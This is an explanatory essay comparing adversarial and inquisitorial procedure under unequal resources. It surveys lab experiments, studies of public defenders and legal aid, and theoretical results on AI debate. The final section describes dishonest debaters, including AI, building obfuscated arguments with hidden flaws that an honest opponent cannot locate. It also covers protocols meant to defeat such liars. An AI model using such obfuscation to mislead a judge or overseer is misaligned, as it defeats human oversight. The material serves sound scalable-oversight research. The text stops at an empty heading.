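When nobody else knew anything about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When the party who deserved to win had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. An opponent's questions help a judge only if the opponent has some idea what to ask, and a larger budget may not provide that idea. The experiment compared having a clue with having none, so it does not show how good the clue must be.

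*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker 2000) used the same data to study proceedings in which the decisive fact was never revealed. Shin's theory implies that adversarial procedure should do better in these cases when one party is known to be better informed, because the judge can hold that party's silence against it.

Block and Parker found the opposite. Inquisitorial decisions were more accurate, while adversarial decision makers were more inclined to divide the disputed sum equally. A judge who divides the sum equally makes no use of the parties' silence, which fits Esponda and Vespa's evidence that people correct badly for selection. But the comparison also has a selection problem, because the two procedures may have failed to uncover the fact in different kinds of cases.

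### When evidence costs one side more

Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey varied the cost of evidence directly in *Information gatekeepers* (2011). Two adversaries could pay for public information about an unknown fact to influence a decision maker. Neither could hide an unfavourable result, so the experiment isolated the choice of how long to keep buying information. The paper's theory resembles Pesendorfer's account of advocates with unequal information costs.

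A simple version of such a game shows where the stopping rule comes from. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right, and each piece of evidence favours the correct side two times out of three. The judge rules for the side with more evidence in its favour. As in Pesendorfer's model, only the advocate who is behind has a reason to pay for another piece. When the two are level, the next piece is free.

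Suppose A is two pieces of evidence behind, and B would give up if B fell two behind. The judge now puts A's chance of being right at 20%. If A plans to continue until three behind, this figure will eventually fall to 11%, when A quits, or rise to 80%, when B quits. New evidence should leave the judge's belief unchanged on average, so the chance of reaching 80% is (20 − 11)/(80 − 11), or 13%. A would have to pay for an average of 2.3 pieces to get that chance, so continuing is worthwhile only if each piece costs less than about 6% of the value of winning. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 16% for an advocate who is only one piece behind.

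If a piece of evidence costs each advocate 7% of the value of winning, each should buy more when one piece behind and quit when two pieces behind. If A's cost rises to 20% and B's stays the same, A should quit as soon as B takes the lead. B then needs a lead of only one piece to win, which makes a comeback easier, so B should keep buying until it is three pieces behind.

| Cost of each piece to A and to B | A quits when behind by | B quits when behind by | Accuracy when A is right | Accuracy when B is right | Average accuracy |
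|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% and 7% | 2 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% and 7% | 1 | 3 | 53% | 93% | 73% |

Brocas and colleagues show that, in their model, when one adversary's costs rise, that adversary collects less evidence and the other collects more. Participants in the laboratory also bought more evidence when their own cost was low and when their opponent's was high.

The participants made mistakes in 15% of their decisions. They bought evidence in 39% of the cases where the theory predicted stopping, and stopped in 8% of the cases where it predicted buying. The theory predicts that people will switch suddenly from always buying to never buying, but they bought less and less often around the predicted point. They showed little sign of learning over 40 matches.

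These mistakes go against the advocates' own interests but need not harm the judge. If A and B in the example made them at the same rates, accuracy would stay at about 80% when their costs were equal and would rise from 73% to about 76% when A's were higher. It would rise because A sometimes fights on when giving up would be cheaper. Reluctance to quit may therefore slightly reduce the effect of unequal costs, though most of the loss of accuracy remains.

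The experiment supports the prediction that an advocate searches harder when the opponent has higher costs, whereas a favourite in Katz's contest makes less effort. The predictions differ because the two games have different rules. People played one game roughly as predicted, but this does not show which game is more like a trial. The main limitation of *Information gatekeepers* as a guide to courts is that all its evidence was public, whereas litigants can usually hide an expert's unfavourable opinion.

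### Spending when the true side has a head start

Advocates with equal means may still choose to spend unequally. In another laboratory experiment, a defendant first decided whether to pay for precautions against an accident. If harm occurred, the parties could settle, and if they failed to agree, they went to trial. Each side then chose how much to spend on the trial and paid its own costs whatever the outcome.

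The side in the right had a head start, which was added to its spending, and the side with the higher total won. If the head start was $30, for example, a defendant in the wrong had to spend over $30 more than the plaintiff to win. A larger head start represented a more inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge's own findings count for more.

If the head start is a share *h* of the damages at stake, then in equilibrium the two sides together spend an average of 1 − *h* of the damages, and the true side wins with probability (1 + *h*<sup>2</sup>)/2. With no head start, they spend the full amount of the damages on average, and the true side wins 50% of the time. With a head start of half the damages, they spend half as much, and the true side wins 62.5% of the time.

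The false side must spend more than the head start to have any chance, so it either gives up or spends heavily. When *h* is one half, it spends three times as much as the true side on average, although neither is richer. Under the contest formula, two sides with equal stakes and costs always spend equally. In a more decisive contest, where the higher total always wins, the resource ratio can be high because one side is wrong. A judge who saw the spending could use it as a clue to which side that is.

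The results partly supported the predictions. Under the more inquisitorial rule, litigants spent less, careful defendants won more often, and fewer disputes settled. Potential defendants also took more care, although this effect was not always statistically significant. But the experimenters themselves gave the head start to the side that was right. They therefore assumed that the judge's own findings favour the truth, and tested only how litigants respond.

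### Experts who can lie

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studied experts who could say whatever they liked, unlike the participants in the experiments on searching and spending, who could not invent evidence. In the study, 324 students answered mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers, and students gained 50 cents for a correct choice and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

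For each problem, two students saw the correct answer and advised the rest. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Listeners knew that one expert wanted to mislead them but not which one.

This competition alone usually did not improve the listeners' answers. It helped when both experts named the correct answer, which sometimes happened even though one of them gained from the listeners' mistakes. Listeners seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth.

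Boudreau and McCubbins then fined experts for lying. Such a fine raises costs only for the false side, whereas a spending cap restricts both sides. An expert gained a dollar for each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and there were 11 listeners, so a $15 fine exceeded anything a lie could earn. The $15 fine raised the chance of a correct answer by 56%. Under a $1 fine, a lie was still profitable if it misled more than one listener, yet the experts were not significantly less truthful than under the $15 fine.

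Letting the experts argue also helped. Each could give up to three reasons and respond to the other's. The expert who gained from listeners' mistakes always lied and the other always told the truth, so they contradicted each other every time, but listeners still did better than students who worked alone. In some sessions each reason cost a dollar. Both experts paid the same price, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one can afford to reply.

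Boudreau and McCubbins did study inequality among the listeners, whose SAT mathematics scores ranged from as low as 450 to a perfect 800. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), they report that listeners with lower scores still made worse decisions when the experts only stated their answers. Fines, a threat of verification and an exchange of reasons each closed this gap. None of them did as well at closing the gap between decisions on hard and easy problems, so good advocacy seems to make up for an unskilled judge more readily than for a difficult question.

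The fines are hard to copy outside a laboratory. The experimenters could punish every lie because they knew every answer, but a court that knew the answers would not need the experts. The exchange of reasons does not depend on knowing the answers in advance, since the listeners judged the arguments for themselves.

### Human debaters and hidden stories

In some studies of AI debate, people play the part of the AI. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of written arguments did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, about stories hidden from the judge, but let the judge question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

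Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, which has only one adviser. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both conditions. The advantage of debate therefore came from having an opponent, not from longer arguments. Overall, debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies.

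In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the true side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. These cases made up about 7% of all debates, so accuracy might have risen to about 91% if the true side had never missed anything. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. These errors suggest that greater skill would help debaters avoid omissions but could also help consultants hide evidence. In other human debates, some arguments contained errors that neither side could find, a problem that more careful reading might not solve.

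Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then a leading AI model, as the debater and the consultant. With GPT-4, judges did no better in debate than in consultancy. Human advocates made debate more accurate than GPT-4 did, and consultancy less accurate. This suggests that an advocate's skill helps the judge when both sides have it and harms the judge when the advocate has no opponent. The comparison is only suggestive, because people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill.

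The study had only 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, when some judges had more practice. That practice would presumably have helped them in consultancy, so the timing probably does not explain debate's advantage.

Michael and colleagues designed their debates for equally capable opponents, and their debaters were of broadly similar ability. The only mismatch they tested was consultancy, in which one side is missing altogether. Their results therefore show the value of a competent opponent, but not how much weaker that opponent could be before the value disappears. To measure the cases in between, an experimenter could pair a strong debater with a weak one and have them argue each question twice, before different judges, swapping answers between debates. That would show how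 much judges' accuracy rises when the stronger debater is right and how much it falls when the stronger debater is wrong.

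## What real courts show about better-resourced lawyers

Unequal advocates face each other in court every day, and researchers can measure how much a better lawyer changes outcomes. It is much harder to find out whether the new outcomes are more accurate, because there is no list of correct verdicts to compare them with.

### Repeat players and misleading win rates

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, such as an injured motorist or a person accused of a crime, and repeat players, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor. Repeat players know how similar cases went, have ready access to specialists, get to know the court's staff and can absorb an occasional loss. They can also litigate to get a favourable rule. Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers, which could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer dispute they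 could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases.

Galanter suggested that adversarial courts increase this advantage because they treat the parties as if both had the same money and skill. He offered all this as conjecture. He did not equate repeat players with the rich, since a wealthy person accused of a crime is a one-shotter. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe Galanter's essay as perhaps the most widely cited in the field of law and society.

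In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, business and government plaintiffs won more often than individual plaintiffs did. This seems to support the view that better-resourced parties have an advantage in court, but win rates also depend on which disputes the parties settle before a verdict. Suppose a company faces 100 claims, half of them valid, in a court that decides 80% of cases correctly regardless of the parties' wealth. If every claim went to trial, the company would win 50. If it settled 40 of the valid claims first, it would win 42 of the remaining 60, or 70%, even though it has no advantage in court.

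Galanter's figures on the United States Supreme Court show how hard it is to allow for litigants' choices about which cases to appeal. The government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of its appeals, and it may have won so many because it selected them carefully. But in the mid-1960s it also won 56% of its opponents' appeals, even though the appealing side usually won two-thirds of the time at that court. The government did not choose those cases, so it may have won them through better advocacy or because its opponents appealed too readily.

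Clients and lawyers also choose each other. Abrams and Yoon (2007) point out in *The Luck of the Draw* that people with strong cases may gravitate to the best lawyers and make them look even better than they are. If the best lawyers instead attract the hardest cases, they look worse than they are. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying courts that assign lawyers at random.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

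From April 1993, court staff in Philadelphia sent every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

Many defendants later changed lawyers, because of a conflict of interest or because they found the money to hire their own. Only 59% of those assigned to a public defender still had one at the formal arraignment, while 15.5% of the others had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment and divided each difference in outcomes by 0.44, the difference between those two shares. The estimates in the last column also adjust for defendant and case characteristics.

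| Outcome | First assigned private counsel | First assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Pleaded guilty to some charge | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |

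Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% and life sentences by 62%. The result for life sentences is more secure. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions is only 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. With them, it is 11 points, but that estimate is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once.

Anderson and Heaton also compared defendants by who actually represented them, as most earlier researchers had done. In that comparison, the effect on murder convictions disappeared and the effect on life sentences shrank to 5 points. In these data, the way clients were sorted among lawyers had hidden most of the difference the lawyers made.

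Much of the benefit probably came from negotiation. Public defenders' clients were as likely as the others to be convicted of something, but more of them pleaded guilty, perhaps often to a lesser charge that ruled out a life sentence. A lawyer gets a good plea bargain by persuading a prosecutor and a client rather than a judge, so the study is better evidence that representation matters than that judges are easy to sway.

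### Money, skill and organisation

In Philadelphia, public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could hire experts without asking a judge. Appointed lawyers received a flat $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial, or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. The median defence in comparable federal murder cases took 436 hours. An appointed lawyer in Philadelphia who did that much work for $2,000 would have earned less than $5 an hour. The lawyer could earn more by preparing little and going to trial.

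Studies that compare lawyers within one system come closer to isolating the effect of a lawyer's skill. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008) examines 11,866 felony cases that the Las Vegas public defender's office assigned at random among 76 of its lawyers. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th percentile. Ten years of experience shortened the average sentence by 17%, but the rank of the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. Knowing which lawyer handled a case doubled the share of the variation in sentences that Abrams and Yoon could explain.

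In the Texas county that includes Austin, private lawyers take turns representing poor defendants. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) covers 20,895 misdemeanour charges and 180 of these lawyers. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile of effectiveness to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points, from a base of about 53%. Here the better lawyers had less experience and came from lower-ranked law schools. Together with the Las Vegas results, this suggests that a client with money could not reliably buy skill by choosing a lawyer based on credentials.

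Pay matters even when the lawyer stays the same. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, used court records from another large Texas jurisdiction, where defendants with court-assigned lawyers did worse than those who hired their own. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the cases and to the same lawyers getting worse results when the court assigned them than when a client hired them. Clients were not assigned at random, so hidden differences between cases could account for some of this. The comparison closest to a pure change in budget comes from a working paper by Landon (2024), cited by Mikdash and colleagues. A statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay was associated with 5.5% fewer dismissals and 6.5% more incarceration.

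*Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov, 2022) compares public defenders with appointed private lawyers in San Francisco, where official guidelines call for similar pay. The public defender's office avoids representing more than one person accused over the same incident, so it takes one and leaves the others to private lawyers. Its lawyer has about an hour to choose. Shem-Tov found no difference in charges, criminal history, age or race between the defendants the office took and those it left, although the head of the office claimed that it took the hardest case and the bar association suspected that it took the easiest.

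Among 7,164 such defendants, having a public defender reduced the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points (6.4%) and the chance of prison by 1.8 percentage points (22%), and shortened prison terms by about 10%. The true effects may be larger, because a public defender who gets evidence excluded can help everyone accused in the case, including those with private lawyers. The private lawyers had a median of 22 years' experience, compared with six for the public defenders. The public defenders may have done better because of the people their office attracted or because they could share knowledge, but Shem-Tov could not fully separate the two explanations.

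These results suggest that publicly funded lawyers may not be enough to remedy unequal resources, because a government can pay for a lawyer without paying for preparation. In 2012, for example, Philadelphia raised its fee for the lead lawyer in a death-penalty case to $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial. Lawyers no longer earned more by going to trial, but they still weren't paid more for spending more hours on preparation.

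How an office divides its work may also matter. According to *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025), reformers and the American Bar Association strongly favour having one defender follow a client throughout over passing the case from lawyer to lawyer. But public defenders' clients in San Francisco had better outcomes than private lawyers' clients, even though more of them changed lawyers (52% compared with 21%). Continuity may help, but an office's other strengths can evidently outweigh a lack of it.

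Anderson and Heaton suggest a different remedy, making the outcome depend less on the lawyer. If the defence could question prosecution witnesses before the trial and see more of the evidence, a talent for improvised cross-examination would matter less.

### Randomised offers of legal help

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) report a trial of 207 people appealing decisions about their unemployment benefits. A lottery decided who was offered representation by the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic that law students run under faculty supervision. Claimants with an offer won 76% of the time and those without one won 72%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the offers delayed decisions by about two weeks.

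*Iatrogenic Legal Assistance*, a 2011 blog post, reported that the offers of legal help hurt claimants. The delay supports that reading, but the win rates show neither that the offers did harm nor that lawyers are useless. With 207 people, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the offers could have lowered the win rate by 8 points or raised it by 16. Many claimants without an offer also found help elsewhere. *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* objects that the trial tested an offer from novices, when the important question is what experienced lawyers achieve.

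The same researchers then studied tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) compared offers of full representation by professional lawyers with offers of limited help, such as filling in court forms. In a district court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one-third of those offered limited help. A companion trial in a specialised housing court found no significant difference.

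In a randomised trial in New York City, Seron and colleagues (2001) found that courts gave final judgments against 22% of tenants who were offered a lawyer and 51% of those who were not. In 2017, the city began to phase in a right to free counsel for low-income tenants. Cassidy and Currie (2023) used its gradual introduction across the city to study its effects. Tenants who gained lawyers became less likely to lose possession of their homes or face an eviction warrant, and they owed less money.

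These effects are easier to compare as changes in the client's odds of a good outcome. The contest formula relates those odds to spending.

| Comparison | Good outcome for the client | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or limited help, Massachusetts district court | Keeps the home | 33% to 67% | 4.0 |
| Offer of a lawyer or none, New York | No final judgment | 49% to 78% | 3.7 |
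| Public defender or appointed counsel, Philadelphia | No murder conviction | 44% to 55% | 1.6 |
| 90th or 10th percentile lawyer, Texas | Dismissal | 50% to 56% | 1.3 |
| Offer of student help or none, unemployment appeals | Wins the appeal | 72% to 76% | 1.2 |
| Public defender or appointed counsel, San Francisco | No conviction | 37% to 41% | 1.2 |

The two largest effects were among tenants who might otherwise have faced a landlord's lawyer alone. Replacing one lawyer with a better one changed the odds much less, as one would expect if legal work has diminishing returns.

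The unemployment appeals do not fit this pattern, and the judge's role is a more plausible explanation than their high starting win rate. Odds four times better would still have raised that rate from 72% to 91%, well outside the margin of error. Officials who hear benefit appeals often question the parties themselves, so a claimant without a lawyer may still get the important facts across. A judge who helps unrepresented tenants could likewise make a lawyer less valuable in a specialised housing court. But the two Massachusetts trials also differed in their lawyers and in how they selected clients, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered.

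### What a changed verdict reveals about accuracy

These effects are changes in case outcomes, and the court records don't show whether they made verdicts more accurate. Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders prevent 11 murder convictions among every 100 defendants. Accuracy would rise by 11 percentage points if all 11 people were innocent of murder, fall by 11 if all were guilty, and stay the same if half were innocent.

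The question is slightly easier if we weigh the judge's errors by the harm they do. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the public defenders reduce the total harm as long as more than one in ten of the people they save from conviction are innocent. That may well be true, but we can't confirm it from the study.

Random assignment does show that some verdicts are wrong. Anderson and Heaton observe that, on nearly every theory of punishment, a defendant's lawyer should make no difference to the outcome. The two groups of defendants should contain the same proportion of murderers, so murder conviction rates of 56.5% and 45.5% cannot both be correct. Whatever the true proportion, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 percentage points, so at least one must be 5.5% or more. Some of these errors may be deliberate, since a prosecutor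 can let someone who committed murder plead guilty to a lesser charge.

The trials with tenants have the same limitation. In the slides *Randomized Evaluation*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy list the accuracy of decisions among the problems that arise when people represent themselves in an adversarial system. But whether tenants keep their homes measures their success, not whether the court decided accurately. A lawyer may win by proving that the landlord neglected repairs, or by finding a flaw in the paperwork of a landlord who is owed the rent. If landlords are usually right, helping tenants could reduce accuracy even though it makes the contest more equal.

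### Evidence that could separate the two

Exonerations can reveal some wrong verdicts. Harmon and Lofquist (2005) compared prisoners whom courts exonerated after a death sentence with innocent prisoners who were executed. Anderson and Heaton cite the comparison as evidence that lawyers' skill affected the outcomes of capital cases. It suggests that good lawyers help innocent people, but it doesn't measure how much they help guilty ones. Exonerations also usually require years of legal work, so the known mistakes may be those in cases that a good lawyer later took on. Testing stored DNA from all old cases, whether or not anyone requested it, would avoid that bias.

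Comparing exonerations between the two groups in Philadelphia's rotation would be a more direct test, but there are too few convictions. There were about 1,500 murder convictions among defendants first assigned private lawyers and about 260 among those first assigned public defenders. If 2% of the convictions in each group were later proved wrong, there would be about 30 exonerations in the first group and five in the second. The five could easily have been two or eight by chance, so even if public defenders halved the rate of wrongful conviction, the difference might not be detectable.

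Comparing judges' and juries' verdicts is a way to check accuracy without waiting years. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries tried, and judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials. If both were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, that would imply an accuracy of about 87%. But they hear the same lawyers, so their mistakes may not be independent. If the defence never looked for an alibi witness, the judge and the jury will probably make the same mistake. The comparison could detect a jury that was swayed by a lawyer's eloquence, but not one that lacked evidence because a lawyer couldn't afford to look for it.

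A third approach is to ask which clients benefit most. Mikdash and colleagues find that better lawyers raise dismissal rates about twice as much for Black defendants as for white ones, and that legally ambiguous cases account for this difference. Good lawyers may be correcting mistakes where mistakes are likely, but the contest formula also predicts larger effects in close cases, even if lawyers have no tendency to favour the truth. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 93%.

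A convincing test would therefore have to compare strong and weak cases whose odds are equally far from even. Neutral experts could grade the evidence in each file before the court assigned a lawyer. Researchers could then check whether better lawyers help defendants with a good defence more than the formula predicts, and those with a poor defence less. Existing studies have only rough substitutes for such grades. California Policy Lab's summary of Shem-Tov's work, *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?*, reports larger effects in more serious cases and for people with longer criminal records, but a serious charge may rest on strong or weak evidence.

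Comparing people accused over the same incident holds much of the evidence constant. In 89 Philadelphia murder cases with two defendants, where one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients and 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients were acquitted of everything. A split verdict can be correct, because codefendants may have played different parts in a killing. But the court assigned lawyers by rotation, so there is no obvious reason for public defenders to have had more of the innocent defendants. Either the public defenders won acquittals for some guilty clients, or the appointed lawyers failed some innocent ones, and nobody has yet found a way to tell how often each happened.

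## What the true side must compute to win an AI debate

Theorists who study AI debate can prove how much computing the true side needs to win in simplified debates. They can define exactly what such a debate must establish and what each debater is capable of, which nobody can do for a murder trial. Under some rules, an honest debater with enough computing power to solve the problem can beat any liar, but under others, a liar can use little computation to produce an argument that an equally strong opponent has no feasible way to refute.

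### What optimal play takes for granted

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The main theorem of *AI safety via debate* is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer after a debate of polynomial length, as long as both debaters play optimally.

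Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know exactly how many primes have at most 100 binary digits. She splits the range in half and states a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, Alice splits that half, and they repeat this until a single number remains after 100 rounds. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count before it, and whether the last number is prime. If Alice's total is wrong and her counts add up, at least one of the first two counts must also be wrong. The same is true each time she splits a half with a wrong count, so if Bob always picks such a half, he will end at a number that Alice has misclassified.

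But Bob has to know which count is wrong. If he guessed, and only one count was wrong each time, his chance of ending at the false claim would be one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem assumes optimal play, which means that each debater makes the best possible move however much computing it takes to find. This in effect gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so a ratio between their resources has no meaning. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE.

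### Truths that take many arguments to show

Unlimited computing power helps a debater little if they run out of time to speak. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the world as a list of features that both debaters know. Each debater can make *N* arguments, and each argument truthfully reveals one feature. The judge works out the correct probability given the revealed features, but ignores why the debaters chose them.

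If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, the true side can reveal all of them by itself, and the judge reaches the right answer. With one more relevant feature, the judge can be completely wrong.

Some questions are harder for the true side than for the false side. Suppose a plan will succeed only if ten independent conditions hold, each with a 50% chance, and all ten do hold. After the true side has proved five of them, the judge puts the chance of success at about 3%. Even after it has proved nine, the judge puts the chance at only 50%. The false side doesn't need to make an argument. It only has to avoid helping the true side prove the conditions.

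The false side can also stall. In a variant of the model, it reveals an unlikely problem that would ruin the plan, and the true side must use an argument to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey note that a single objection may take several arguments to answer. If the false side raises ten objections that each take five arguments to answer, the true side needs 50 arguments just to respond, so equal speaking time is not enough.

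One suggested way to detect such failures is to reverse the order of speaking. If the judge is 80% confident in an answer when one debater speaks last and 40% confident when the other does, at least one of those figures must be off by at least 20 percentage points.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the results of separate surveys. Each argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and each debater uses its strongest ones. Suppose the odds start even, the true side has ten arguments, the false side has four, and each argument doubles the odds in its favour. A judge who hears all 14 will favour the true side by 64 to 1. If the true side has time to make only three and the false side makes all four, the judge will favour the false side by 2 to 1. If the true side has time to make five, the judge will favour it however much time the false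 side has, because the false side has only four arguments to make.

### Errors that nobody can find

In the feature model, the true side always knows which facts would help, but real debaters may know a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters got away with vague answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore required each debater to make specific claims, and after each round the debate continued on a single disputed claim. They also introduced cross-examination, which in AI debate means questioning a saved copy of the opponent that does not know what has been said since it was saved. These rules made evasion harder, but *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with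 a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, about five of the claims will be false, but the debater does not need to know which ones. An honest opponent who also doesn't know which claims are false can say only that each step might be wrong.

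As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make an argument that looked much like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They did not measure how often judges were fooled. Two honest arguments that they mapped had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

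Checking a few steps of a long argument is unlikely to catch an isolated error. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time, the argument looks the same to the judge as a sound one, so the judge must either accept some false conclusions or reject true ones along with them.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or so robust that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified this way. An expert may be rightly 90% confident of something but unable to explain it in steps that a layperson can check.

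### A composite number that looks prime

The clearest example involves factoring. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2<sup>8050</sup> by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is not 1, so 8,051 is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, but this calculation does not reveal them.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into 11 intervals of eight and states for each one that it contains no factor. Ten of these statements are true, but the one about 82 to 89 is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Bob can find the error by trying each number.

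He could not do this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number that Barnes and Christiano use as their example. Alice could divide the possible factors into two ranges, claim that neither contains a factor, and then divide whichever range Bob chose. To choose correctly every time, Bob would have to find a factor, but Alice can make her claims without knowing the factors. Both can quickly confirm that the number is composite, so they know that her argument contains an error. Bob might still need vastly more computing power than Alice to win, even though he is right.

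The example depends on factoring being hard. As of July 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still described factoring as a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. If someone found one, the example would fail, but the physics arguments do not depend on factoring. Barnes and Christiano did not expect factoring to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They worried more about the physics arguments because those had no distinctive form.

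### Making the liar show every step

One solution is to require a complete argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which both the judge and the honest debater can work efficiently.

Suppose Alice claims 1,024 receipts add up to $50,300, when the true total is $50,000. She first states the running total after 512 receipts. Bob has added up the receipts himself. If her figure matches his, the error must be in the second half. Otherwise, there must be an error in the first. He chooses a half that contains an error, and Alice states the running total at its midpoint. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single receipt. Alice says it raised the total from $31,200 to $31,540, but the judge looks at the receipt and sees that it was for $40.

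The same method works for any step-by-step computation. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this within that half until one step is left, and the judge checks that step. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. If a step requires human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, the judge consults a person about that step alone.

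A faster version uses cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every step at once. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong and the earlier results it depends on, and the judge reads only those. For a computation of *T* steps, an honest debater on either side needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, slightly more than it takes to run the computation once. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

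A liar with unlimited computing power cannot win under these rules. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps does not follow from the earlier ones, and Bob will find it by doing the computation himself. If her answer is true and every step is correct, Bob has no error to point out. Neither result relies on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

Unlike in the contest formula, where more spending always helps, the true side wins once it has enough resources to do the whole computation, however much larger the liar's budget is. If Bob can check only 30% of the steps, and Alice hides one error without knowing which steps he will check, he has a 30% chance of catching her. If she can predict which steps he will check, he has no chance.

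People do not always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for noisy judgement. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning. Alice must decide which studies have clear flaws, and she estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If Bob thinks this estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate.

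Small errors in these estimates could add up, so the number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to them. If a change of one percentage point in every estimate can change the probability of the final answer by up to *K* points, the number of judgements grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, but not with the length of the computation. With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 requires about 20 million judgements. The proof was meant to show how this number grows, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgements.

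The larger limitation is that someone must be able to write out the complete argument. Alice cannot defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime under this rule, because she could never list every possible factor. The rule also excludes an honest debater whose best argument is too long to write down. When the task is to find a solution and justify it, the guarantee accounts for the computation needed to check the solution but not to find it. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately, and the final check is only as reliable as the person who makes it, so a liar can still look for systematic errors to exploit.

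### Hired computers and blockchain disputes

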